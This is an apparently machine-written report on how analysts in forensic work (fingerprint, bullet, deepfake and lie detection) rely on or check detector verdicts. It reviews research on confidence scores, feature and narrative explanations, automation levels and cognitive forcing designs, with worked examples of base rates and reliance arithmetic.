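# Human-AI collaboration in forensic work: how scores, explanations and narratives affect whether analysts check a detector's verdict

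## What analysts and detectors each do in forensic work

Forensic science applies scientific methods to the evidence in an investigation or trial, such as fingerprints, bullets, faces on video, voices and the contents of a phone. For most of its history, people did all the judging, but software now shares the work. It searches databases of fingerprints and faces, sorts the files on a seized phone, scores how similar two bullets are and labels recordings genuine or fake. In this setting, human-AI collaboration means that software produces an answer about a piece of evidence and a person decides what to do with that answer.

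In this report, an analyst is a person doing forensic work, such as a fingerprint or face examiner, a crime-linkage or intelligence analyst, a fraud investigator, or a digital forensics specialist. A detector is any program that classifies, scores or ranks an item of evidence. Analysts can check a detector's output or defer to it, and the choice matters a good deal when the detector is wrong. What the detector shows them, and when they see it, may affect that choice.

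### From the crime scene to the court report

A fingerprint left at a crime scene is called a mark, or latent print. Analysts compare it with reference prints, which police collect deliberately from known people. Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe the usual process in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. An analyst first decides whether the mark is good enough to use. If investigators already have a suspect with prints on file, the analyst may compare the two by eye, and a match makes a database search unnecessary. Otherwise the mark goes into an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), the search software that police forces use worldwide.

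Before the system can search for a mark, the software, the analyst or both in turn plot its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks. The software compares a map of the points' geometry with the maps in its database and returns the closest prints, each with a similarity score. The analyst then typically compares the top 10 to 20 with the mark by eye. *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data* explains that minutiae in two impressions of one finger never correspond precisely, because surface, humidity and the way the finger touched all alter them, so someone has to judge whether a discrepancy is distortion or a different finger.

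Analysts make that judgement using a method called ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. During analysis, they study the mark alone and decide whether it is worth comparing. They then compare it side by side with the reference print. In evaluation, they reach one of three conclusions, which *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* calls individualization (one finger made both), exclusion and inconclusive. A second analyst then examines the prints again to verify the result.

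The Dutch national police arrange this sequence so that one analyst's opinion does not influence the next's, according to Riemen, who manages their system. One analyst launches the search but never assesses the result, and another reviews the candidates. If a candidate looks right, two more analysts examine the mark separately, without knowing what anyone else concluded. The system shows them the reference print only after they have analysed the mark, and it never shows names. If the two agree on an identification, the software assembles the court report from their opinions and their charts of corresponding points. If they disagree, three further analysts may take the case, and if those three still disagree after discussion, the most cautious opinion stands. A search that finds nothing is repeated twice, with fresh encoding, before the system reports no recognition.

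*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a test of 156 practising analysts, who compared marks with prints that the FBI's database had returned. When the mark and print came from different sources, 0.2% of responses were false identifications. When they came from the same source, 4.2% were false exclusions. One analyst made most of the false identifications, and no other analyst repeated any of them, but a second analyst did repeat 15% of the false exclusions. A second examination would therefore probably have caught the false identifications but missed some of the false exclusions. The analysts compared one pair of prints at a time, so the figures exclude any effect of a ranked list on their judgement.

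### The terms, on the same example

The candidate list is the ranked set of possible matches that a search returns for comparison. A verdict is the detector's answer on one item. AFIS gives its verdict implicitly by ranking one print first, while other detectors return "match", "fake" or "fraud" outright. A confidence score is the number a detector attaches to a verdict to indicate how certain that verdict is. In a fingerprint search, the similarity score serves this purpose. Confidence in one verdict differs from overall accuracy, which is measured across many items. In a benchmark that Gibb and Riemen cite, the best system missed the right person in about 1.9% of searches with a right index finger, but that figure can't establish whether the top print on a particular list is the right one. A high score can also mislead, because a bigger database contains more strangers whose prints happen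 to resemble the one being searched.

Some detectors also give reasons for their verdicts. A feature explanation shows which inputs changed the score and by how much. In a fingerprint comparison, it might colour the minutiae that raised the top candidate's score. A narrative explanation gives reasons in prose, usually written by a language model, such as a paragraph on the pattern and ridge endings that two prints share. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the verdict. Transparency is a broader term for how much a detector discloses about its accuracy, confidence, inputs and method.

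Reliance is how often the analyst's final decision follows the detector's verdict, counted separately for right and wrong verdicts. An analyst over-relies by identifying the top candidate as the source when the true source is ranked ninth or is not in the database, and under-relies by rejecting a true match. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for evidence.

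Fingerprint analysts use "verification" to mean the second examination, but in the wider sense it means testing a verdict against evidence that does not come from the detector. Such evidence includes the ridges on the window frame, if the analyst reads them without relying on the software's map of them, and proof that the candidate was in prison on the night of the burglary. Looking at the score again is not verification, because the score comes from the detector.

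### The roles a detector can have

In the burglary case, the detector searches and proposes matches, and people decide. Face recognition often works the same way. According to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* (February 2026), the FBI's search returns a ranked list, and the bureau describes what its AI tools produce as investigative leads. The reporter is unimpressed by the word "leads" because a lead's effect depends on whether people treat it as a suggestion to test or as an answer. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) examines how analysts use a UK tool for crime linkage, the attempt to find offences by the same person.

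Digital investigators have a different problem, because a few seized devices hold more than anyone can read. The detector acts as a triage filter that groups or ranks the files, and the investigator starts at the top. Magnet Forensics' *AI in digital forensics*, a sponsored article from a company that sells such software, cites an industry report in which 68% of specialists in digital forensics and incident response already use AI in their work. The company maintains that investigators still decide what the files mean and what value they have as evidence. *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI-driven from AI-assisted investigation, and counts triage and the ranking of files as assistance. This seems to understate the filter's influence, because if it ranks the decisive message 40,000th, in practice nobody will read it. Investigators can reject a bad candidate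 they are shown, but they have no occasion to question the ranking of a file they never see.

A detector can also advise on the item the analyst is judging, in which case it matters whether the advice comes before or after the analyst forms an opinion. RisCanvi, which prison officials in Catalonia use to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, gives its assessment first, and the official then confirms or modifies it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that officials depart from its assessment only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This may well be over-reliance, but the two figures cannot establish how often officials followed a wrong assessment, because the first does not separate right assessments from wrong ones and the second covers only high-risk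 ratings. In *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, Swofford and Champod (2021) present a scheme in which the lowest level of algorithm use reverses this order, holding back the advice until the analyst has an opinion.

The detector becomes a second reader if the laboratory requires that later consultation and a disagreement triggers a formal procedure. Proposals for this role are easier to find than examples from casework. Swofford and Champod thought it achievable for fingerprints in 2021. In May 2026, Osborne's *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* still listed support for quality review among the things AI "might" do in a laboratory.

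Finally, a detector can decide cases by itself and pass only the rest to people. Federal News Network's *Automated fingerprint matching at FBI allows employees to shift to higher-value work* reports that the FBI can process up to 95% of its 180,000 daily fingerprint submissions "lights out", or without human involvement, which leaves about 9,000 a day. In 2024 the bureau said that examiners physically handled even fewer, under 3% of fingerprint transactions, according to Biometric Update's *FBI biometric fingerprint lab gets a party on its 100th birthday*. The unit once employed 400 to 500 people and now has fewer than 100. However, these submissions are prints taken deliberately for background or criminal record checks, while marks from crime scenes are partial and smudged. In 2011 the US standards institute NIST set out seven tiers of lights-out searching for such marks and considered only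 the lowest two feasible then or soon after. By 2023, fingerprint laboratories were beginning to explore it in daily work, according to Gibb and Riemen.

Detectors now handle searching, triage and the automatic processing of clean prints. The FBI listed 50 uses of AI in 2025, up from 19 a year earlier. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* counts nine labelled high-impact, including face recognition and biometric matching. The bureau had not yet completed the required impact assessments on bias, safety and performance. Detectors have made less progress in comparing one piece of evidence with another. Firearms examiners still inspect bullets by eye under a comparison microscope, as *Interactive Visualization Framework for Forensic Bullet Comparisons* (2025) notes.

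### Swofford and Champod's six levels

Swofford and Champod wrote for disciplines such as fingerprint comparison, where, they argued, people on both sides of the debate had come to see it as a choice between the human and the algorithm. They borrowed the idea of levels of automation from self-driving cars. Their levels differ in whether the algorithm runs before or after the analyst forms an opinion, how much the reported result depends on the algorithm, and how the laboratory resolves conflicts between the two.

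| Level | Who judges first | Who or what settles a conflict | What the reported conclusion rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | The analyst, alone | No conflict can arise | The analyst's opinion |
| 1. Algorithm assistance | The analyst; running the detector afterwards is optional | The analyst's discretion | The analyst's opinion |
| 2. Algorithm quality control | The analyst; running the detector afterwards is compulsory | The laboratory's written procedure | The analyst's opinion, with the detector's support |
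| 3. Algorithm informed evaluation | The detector; the analyst sees its output before forming an opinion | The laboratory's written procedure | The detector's output, with the analyst's support |
| 4. Algorithm dominated evaluation | The detector; the analyst only oversees its use | The laboratory's written procedure | The detector's output |
| 5. Algorithm only | The detector, alone | No conflict can arise | The detector's output |

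Most of forensic science outside DNA sits at Level 0. Swofford and Champod also place AFIS searches there, because the software finds prints and a person evaluates them. That classification is open to doubt, since Gibb and Riemen warn that a candidate's rank and score can sway the analyst who evaluates it. If so, the algorithm has a larger role in the whole Dutch workflow than Level 0 allows.

At Level 1, the analyst is free to disregard the algorithm's output. A contrary output may lead the analyst to ask for a colleague's opinion, but it does not enter the report. At Level 2, the analyst's conclusion must meet a set criterion, such as a minimum score from the algorithm, and if it does not, the laboratory formally adjudicates the conflict. The analyst still reaches the opinion without the algorithm's help, so Swofford and Champod expect it to remain admissible in an American court even if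 the judge excludes the algorithm.

At Level 3 the order is reversed, and the analyst sees the score before forming an opinion. The output has to meet the criterion and the analyst has to support it. At Level 4 the analyst gives no opinion on whether two prints match and certifies only that the evidence was suitable for the algorithm and that the laboratory applied it correctly. If a court rejects the algorithm, it will probably reject the conclusion too. Level 5 removes the analyst, which leaves the defence without that witness to cross-examine, and Swofford and Champod doubt that courts would accept this.

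Their account of Level 3 is not entirely consistent. The conclusion at that level is supposed to rest on the algorithm's output, but they also argue that the evidence would probably still stand if the algorithm were excluded, because its output was one factor among many in the expert's opinion. This argument holds only if an analyst who has seen a score can still vouch for an opinion that does not depend on it.

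Swofford and Champod advise laboratories to begin with a short pilot at Level 1 and move up one level at a time, towards Level 2 or 3 for crime-scene fingerprints. They recommend this gradual approach because colleagues may resist algorithms. They cite a review of 136 studies in which statistical prediction was on average about 10% more accurate than expert judgement, and describe how clinicians resisted such findings for decades. Those studies cover matters like diagnosis, parole and academic success, which differ from fingerprint comparison. Swofford and Champod also acknowledge that current fingerprint algorithms do not use every feature that analysts do, and give this as a reason to stop short of Level 4.

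### A display that puts the score first

Firearms analysts compare the fine parallel lines that a rifled barrel scratches into bullets. Statistical models can score how similar the lines are, but few analysts have the training to interpret the output. *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)* (Krishnan and Hofmann, 2021) presents a framework to help them interpret it. The "ensemble" is a nested series of six views that the analyst combines mentally, rather than a formula that pools human and machine votes under uncertainty.

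The barrels of one type of pistol leave six scratched areas on each bullet. To compare two of these bullets, the model compares every area on one with every area on the other, which gives 36 scores between 0 and 1. If the same barrel fired both bullets, six of the 36 scores should be close to 1. The analyst starts with a grid of overall bullet-to-bullet scores and then opens the grid of 36. The analyst then adds, one at a time, the aligned traces of the scratches, the points where the software located the grooves, the wider cross-sections and finally the scans of the bullets. An optional frame marks the six cells that should be high for a match. In Krishnan and Hofmann's example, five of them are high and the sixth is about 0.6. The analyst can use the later views to find out why the sixth is lower, since the bullet may be damaged there or the software may have misplaced a groove. None of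 the views includes a recommendation, because Krishnan and Hofmann believe that recommendations lead to either blind trust or outright dismissal.

The designers considered showing the scans first but decided against it. They reasoned that an analyst who looked at the bullets first would form an opinion, and that people who trust themselves more than an automated system tend to override the system. Levels 1 and 2 of the Swofford and Champod scheme shield the analyst's opinion from the detector. This design openly does the reverse by having the analyst look at the scans with the scores already in mind.

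Six layers of intermediate results give an analyst far more chance of finding a fault in the software than a bare number does. But showing them means losing the one judgement that could have served as independent verification. Krishnan and Hofmann write that their order "guarantees" correct inferences, which is a strong claim to base on other people's laboratory studies of diagnostic reasoning and graph-reading. Supporting it would require testing firearms analysts on bullets of known origin, including some cases that the model gets wrong.

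### Why the order matters, and what "human in the loop" leaves open

Agudo and colleagues directly tested whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing an AI's assessment, though their participants were lay people. They gave 150 participants in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements and asked them to rate guilt as low, medium or high. Half saw the assessment of a supposed AI system before judging, and half judged first. The assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the last. On the last case, 66.2% of those who judged first were accurate, against 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. On the first two cases, 63.2% of those who saw the assessment first got both right, against 35.1% of those who judged first. A second experiment, with 260 participants and clearer evidence, also found that seeing a wrong assessment early moved judgements towards it.

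In the first experiment, judging before seeing the AI's assessment did not reliably improve participants' final accuracy. When those who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, their accuracy dropped to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% for the group that had begun with the AI. Only 25 of the 150 participants across both groups adopted the wrong answer, and most of those who erred chose "medium". An independent first opinion seems to protect the final decision only if it is backed by a safeguard, such as a formal procedure for conflicts. Level 2 has such a procedure, while Level 1 leaves conflicts to the analyst's discretion.

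The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of these arrangements, including Levels 1 to 4, RisCanvi and the six-view bullet display, because it means only that a person takes part somewhere. It does not specify who judges first, whether the person may overrule the detector, what happens if they disagree or whether the court will hear of the disagreement. These details matter more where the law requires human review. Osborne, who studies cognitive bias at New Zealand's public health and forensic science institute, asks for reviewers who have the capability, authority, time, training and information to challenge a tool, and who can describe how it influenced their own thinking.

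Even that may be hard to meet in a well-run office with an accurate detector. Gibb and Riemen observe that if 95% of true matches turn up at rank one, analysts may start to skim or skip the lower ranks. The Dutch police are therefore considering whether to hide the score and shuffle the candidate list, which researchers have tried with working examiners. Gibb and Riemen want more research on how this would affect results and daily operations.

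## Why an explanation might prompt checking or replace it

Analysts may have good reason to skim the lower ranks of a candidate list, because checking takes time and some verdicts are so likely to be right, or matter so little, that a check would waste it. An explanation could help an analyst see which verdicts are worth checking, but it could also lead the analyst to think that none are. Psychologists and computer scientists have competing accounts of which will happen, and these lead to different advice about what a detector should display.

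### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 recordings through a deepfake detector, and 100 of them (1%) are fake. The detector flags 90% of the fakes (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the genuine recordings (its specificity), so it flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine recordings. Only about 15% of its 585 flags are right, even though it gives the right verdict on almost 95% of the recordings overall. Most of the flags are wrong because the base rate, the share of recordings that are fake, is low. If half the recordings were fake, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be right.

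The recordings that the detector passes are much safer. There are 9,415 of them and only 10 are fake, so a "genuine" verdict is wrong about once in 940 times. Whether to check either kind of verdict depends on a simple comparison:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the verdict is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error stands, and c is the work the check requires. If a check takes half an hour and always reveals an error, checking a flag is worthwhile when a false flag would do harm equivalent to more than about 35 minutes of work. Checking a pass is worthwhile only if a missed fake would do harm equivalent to more than about 470 hours. Harms such as wrongful arrest are hard to measure in hours, and the rule assumes that checking never leads an analyst to reject a correct verdict. Still, it shows why a laboratory might reasonably check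 every flag and only a few passes.

Analysts seldom know p, so they estimate it, partly from what the detector shows them. An explanation might reduce c by making the check quicker. It might also lower the analyst's estimate of p without changing p itself, in which case the analyst will skip checks that were worth making.

### Checking as a choice about effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose, though not always consciously, whether to accept an AI's answer or to engage with the task, by doing it themselves or verifying the answer. They weigh the effort of engaging against what a right answer is worth to them. If an explanation takes as long to check as the task takes to do, it should make no difference. Many earlier experiments had found that explanations do little to reduce over-reliance,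 and some researchers concluded that deference to a machine is just how people think. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that in most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took as long as doing the task. For example, to check an AI's reasons for its answer to a reading-comprehension question, people had to do about as much reading as the question itself required.

Five studies with 731 online participants tested the idea on mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the small and medium mazes, people followed wrong answers about as often with the path as without it, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people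 followed wrong answers less often when they saw the path, but not when the same route was written beside the maze as directions such as "left, up, right". Raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also made people follow wrong answers less often. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer.

These results fit the account well, but a maze is a favourable test of it because every wrong answer came with a fault anyone could see, such as a line drawn through a wall. A deepfake detector that mistakes video compression for tampering is unlikely to give an explanation with such an obvious fault.

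*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A path that an AI draws through a maze does this because tracing a path is far quicker than finding one. The person tracing it checks the AI's answer against the maze's walls, which are evidence independent of the AI. Similarly, if an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, a person can verify the answer by reading that sentence.

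Highlighting can also fail completely. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it goes on to call the film terrible. Someone who checks only the highlighted phrases will miss the error. Fok and Weld call this "plausible but wrong", and feature explanations in forensic work seem open to the same problem. A heat map may highlight a jawline that is in fact blurred, but the analyst still has to find out whether tampering or compression blurred it.

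When a system returns a list of candidates, an explanation also has to help the analyst compare them. Fok and Weld illustrate this difficulty with a maze that has three exits. A path to one exit doesn't show which exit is nearest, and they expect people to benefit only if the AI draws the shortest path to all three. Similarly, a chart of corresponding minutiae can show that the top candidate is a good match, but not whether the ninth is a better one.

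Fok and Weld also sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, including fraud detection, no explanation clearly produced that result. The pair did outperform either alone in three of them, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. This pattern supports Fok and Weld's theory less than a new experiment would, because they sorted the tasks themselves when the studies' results were already available.

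They conclude that for a single decision it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, which may sound odd to a forensic analyst. A chart of corresponding ridge endings is useful to someone who can see the ridges, even if the software reached its score in some other way. This seems right when the analyst can check the reasons an explanation gives, but it offers no reassurance about reasons they can't check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Sun (2026), separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation appears to people. A readable and persuasive explanation can misstate how the model reached its answer and give the reader unjustified confidence in it.

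### Reasons as a sign of competence

The effort account assumes that people respond to what an explanation contains, but Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, doubt that they usually do. They start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast thinking that uses rules of thumb from slow, analytical thinking that takes effort. Working through every explanation would require slow thinking, so they suggest that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and apply it case after case. The presence of reasons improves that impression, whatever the reasons are. If so, a bad explanation can increase over-reliance as much as a good one, and making the reasons easier to check will achieve little unless something also makes people look at them.

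Language models may strengthen the effect. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points to the models' assertive phrasing, citations and tidy structure, which resemble expert writing. A model can generate fabricated facts in the same confident prose as true ones, so readers may assume that well-written text is reliable.

The maze studies offer some evidence against this account. If reasons of any kind make an AI seem competent, people should have over-relied on it more with written directions than with no explanation, and they did not. But the experiment was a weak test of whether fluent reasons inspire trust. Directions such as "left, up, right" have none of the authority of a paragraph in a forensic report, and Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features that might affect trust, for example by calling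 the AI's answers "suggestions".

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, notes that the experiments showing a lack of engagement mostly used members of the public with little at stake. He also objects to treating fast thinking as a defect. Experts rely on it to generate likely answers, and he cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition did better than deliberately testing hypotheses. A fingerprint analyst's quick sense that something is off may be worth keeping, and a design that suppresses it could do harm.

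### A story that accounts for the evidence

A third account comes from research on juries. In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) studied people from jury pools and proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story, then choose the verdict that best fits it. On this "story model", jurors base their decision on the story rather than on the original evidence.

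Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, write that whether a juror accepts a story depends on its coverage, meaning how much of the evidence it accounts for, and its coherence. A coherent story doesn't contradict itself or facts the juror believes, resembles what usually happens in the world, and has no missing parts. Confidence also depends on uniqueness, since belief in either of two stories falls if both are coherent.

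Hastie and Pennington's example is the 1995 murder trial of the former football star O.J. Simpson. The prosecution argued that he had left traces of his own blood as he fled the scene and returned home. The defence offered one story in which detectives planted blood and another in which careless technicians contaminated the samples. Each story explained the bloodstains differently, so a juror had to decide which story to believe before deciding what the DNA results proved. The essay explains a verdict that was already known, and Hastie and Pennington acknowledge that they had only sketchy information about the jurors.

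Better evidence comes from experiments that varied how easily people could build a story. This changed their verdicts, although people in every condition remembered the evidence equally well. The role of coverage, or how much of the evidence a story accounts for, is less certain. In *Evidence coverage and argument skills*, people on jury duty justified their verdicts in two shortened trials. Those most certain of their choice did not use the most evidence, so people can apparently feel sure of a story that leaves out much of it.

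A narrative explanation gives the analyst a finished story. A paragraph on why a string of payments is fraudulent can connect the payments to a motive, leave out the ones that don't fit and mention no innocent alternative. These omissions help make the story seem coherent and unique. The story model implies that an analyst may then judge the paragraph instead of the payments. This extends the theory some way beyond its origins, since jurors hear two sides and construct the story themselves. It also applies better to fraud and crime linkage, which involve motives and sequences of events, than to work such as fingerprint comparison, which doesn't.

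An experiment could separate the three accounts by giving analysts wrong verdicts and varying the reasons:

| Account | What an explanation changes | Analyst's response to a wrong verdict with reasons that are quick to check | Analyst's response to a wrong verdict with fluent reasons that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit | The effort of checking | Follows it less often | Follows it about as often as with no reasons |
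| Heuristic trust | How competent the detector seems | Follows it more often | Follows it more often |
| Story model | How well one account hangs together | Follows it less often if the check turns up a fact that contradicts the story | Follows it more often, unless a rival story is available |

More than one account could be true at once. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how people's reliance on a model depends on how likely it seems to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A fluent explanation could make a detector seem so likely to be right that analysts no longer think a check is worth even a small effort.

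### Answering first, or seeing both sides

If people don't examine an AI's reasons on their own, a designer can try to make them. Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to do this that they call cognitive forcing functions. They took the idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

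When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw everything at once followed it 64% of the time, against 48% in the three forcing designs. Those who saw everything at once named the right ingredient in only 8% of these cases, against 27% with forcing. People with no AI named it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half the harm. Over all the meals, forcing made no real difference (57% against 56%). It was also less popular. The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its suggestion was wrong.

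The experiment also favours the heuristic-trust account over the effort account. The AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and the display listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants could therefore spot the omission with little effort by looking at the photograph, yet most of those who saw the list straight away still went along with the AI. However, participants had little to gain from care beyond a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch.

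Miller thinks forcing does not solve the main problem, because the explanation still supports only one answer. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster says what the right decision is and then argues for it, while Prudence asks what the other person has in mind and offers evidence for and against it. He writes that a forcing design is still like Bluster, but with a pause before the advice.

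Miller wants software to work like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three and recommends none of them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then view the evidence for and against the other two. A fingerprint version might show three candidates in random order, with the agreements and conflicts for each.

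Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in support. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. The story model also gives a reason to expect the design to work, because when analysts can see a case for a second candidate, the first is no longer the only coherent account.

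*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that shows people evidence for and against a hypothesis. Its users made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. But they were slightly more likely to reject right answers than people who received a recommendation.

Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, presents it as a better fit for expert fields with serious consequences, including law. The approach would suit a disputed fingerprint better than the triage of 200,000 phone messages. However,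 the same software produces the evidence both for and against a candidate. If it plots a minutia where the mark has only a smudge, the error can count against the right candidate as easily as for the wrong one, and an analyst can find it only by looking at the mark.

### How accuracy can rise while more errors get through

A display that makes analysts more sceptical will tend to catch more wrong verdicts and lose some right ones. Whether the exchange improves accuracy depends on how often the detector is right. Let a be the detector's accuracy, r₁ the rate at which analysts follow it when it is right, and r₂ the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong. On a task with two possible answers, such as real or fake, rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right answer, so:

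analyst's accuracy = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × (1 − r₂)

In another invented case, the detector is right 90% of the time, and analysts follow 90% of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. In 100 cases they accept 81 right verdicts and reject four wrong ones, for an accuracy of 85%. If an explanation makes them a little more trusting and raises both rates by five percentage points, their accuracy rises to 89%. But they now miss 6.5 of the detector's errors per 100 cases instead of 6.0, and accepting every verdict without checking would still be more accurate, at 90%.

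The gain comes entirely from analysts rejecting fewer right verdicts. Because right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by nine to one in this example, a small increase in r₁ outweighs a much larger increase in r₂. An experimenter who reported only the rise from 85% to 89% could present the explanation as a success, and a laboratory that adopted it would accept more of the detector's errors. Fok and Weld raise this concern about studies in which the AI was much better than the people it advised. Explanations improved results in some of these studies, but simply persuading people to defer would have done the same.

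To be more accurate than the detector, analysts have to reject more wrong verdicts than right ones. In the first version of the example, they reject nine right verdicts per 100 cases, so they would need to reject more than nine of the ten wrong ones, but they reject only four. Even at the higher follow rates, they reject 4.5 right verdicts and only 3.5 wrong ones.

The formula doesn't apply to a candidate list, because an analyst who rejects the wrong print still has to find the right one. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and are 80% and 50% accurate on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise exactly when. They accept its answer in those cases and work alone on the rest. Avery's accuracy rises only to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, and Blake's to 55%, although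 neither ever follows a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

Fok and Weld also think it is unfair to judge reliance by how each case turned out. Someone who is 60% accurate and defers to a detector that is 99.999% accurate has made a sensible choice, even when the detector is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge people by whether each person deferred to whichever party was more likely to be right. That standard is better for blaming or excusing an individual analyst, but r₁ and r₂ are still suitable for comparing two displays on the same set of items, because the detector makes the same mistakes under both.

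## Experiments in which people see only a verdict or a score

Researchers can count how often people follow right and wrong verdicts only if they know which verdicts are wrong, and in casework nobody may ever find out. In an experiment, they can invent the verdicts, decide at random who sees them, and compare people's answers with the truth. The simplest experiments show a verdict, rank or score without reasons. The participants are mostly members of the public who do the task online for a small payment, and nobody's liberty depends on their answers. They can usually check a verdict only against the statement, face or picture in front of them. These experiments can therefore show whether a display makes people follow a detector, but they reveal little about verification.

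People who compare faces tend to shift their judgments towards a detector's verdict, while people who judge lies often seem to resist it. Part of this difference comes from how researchers measured the verdict's influence.

### Confident verdicts that someone is lying

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge short written accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. Each account came with a possible motive for lying, such as a larger insurance payment, and a verdict from a fictitious detector. The researchers told about half the participants that the detector was right 89% of the time and the rest that it was right 54% of the time, which roughly matched the accuracy of the verdicts they saw. Each verdict appeared as a mark on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (true), and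 its distance from zero was the confidence score. The researchers divided these scores into five bands, from "indecisive" to "very confident". Participants then gave their own rating on an identical scale, with the marker initially at zero.

The more confident the verdict, the further people's ratings were from it, especially when the verdict was "lie". With the 89% detector, the average rating was 8 points from an indecisive "lie" verdict and 26 points from a very confident one. With the 54% detector, the gap grew from 6 points to 40. The researchers had predicted that high confidence would bring people's ratings closer to the 89% detector's verdicts and make no difference with the 54% detector.

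The paper's title calls this rejection, but the gap is a poor measure of rejection. A mark at −45 leaves a lot of room to move up the scale and almost none to move down. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered zero would be 45 points away from its very confident verdicts and 5 points away from its indecisive ones. Adding the average gap to the middle of each band gives a rough idea of where people's ratings ended up:

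| Detector's verdict | Middle of the band | People's average rating, 89% detector | People's average rating, 54% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lie", very confident | −45 | −19 | −6 |
| "Lie", indecisive | −5 | +3 | +1 |
| "True", indecisive | +5 | +13 | +11 |
| "True", very confident | +45 | +30 | +22 |

On average, people who saw a very confident "lie" verdict from the 89% detector still thought the account was probably a lie, and were much more suspicious than people who saw an indecisive verdict. The averages roughly fit a rule in which people take a little over half of the detector's score and add about six points towards "true". That rule alone would make the gap between people's judgments and the detector's score grow with confidence and be widest for "lie" verdicts, even if people had no special dislike of confident accusations. But some people may have accepted a verdict completely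 while others rejected it, which the averages would not show.

To compare people's final ratings with the detector's scores, Loconte and colleagues used the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve comes from trying every possible cut-off between "lie" and "true" and plotting the share of lies caught against the share of true accounts wrongly flagged. The area beneath it has a simpler meaning:

AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true account (a tie counts as half)

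Suppose a detector gives two lies suspicion scores of 80 and 40, and two true accounts 60 and 10. The lie has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and a true account, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff between "lie" and "true".

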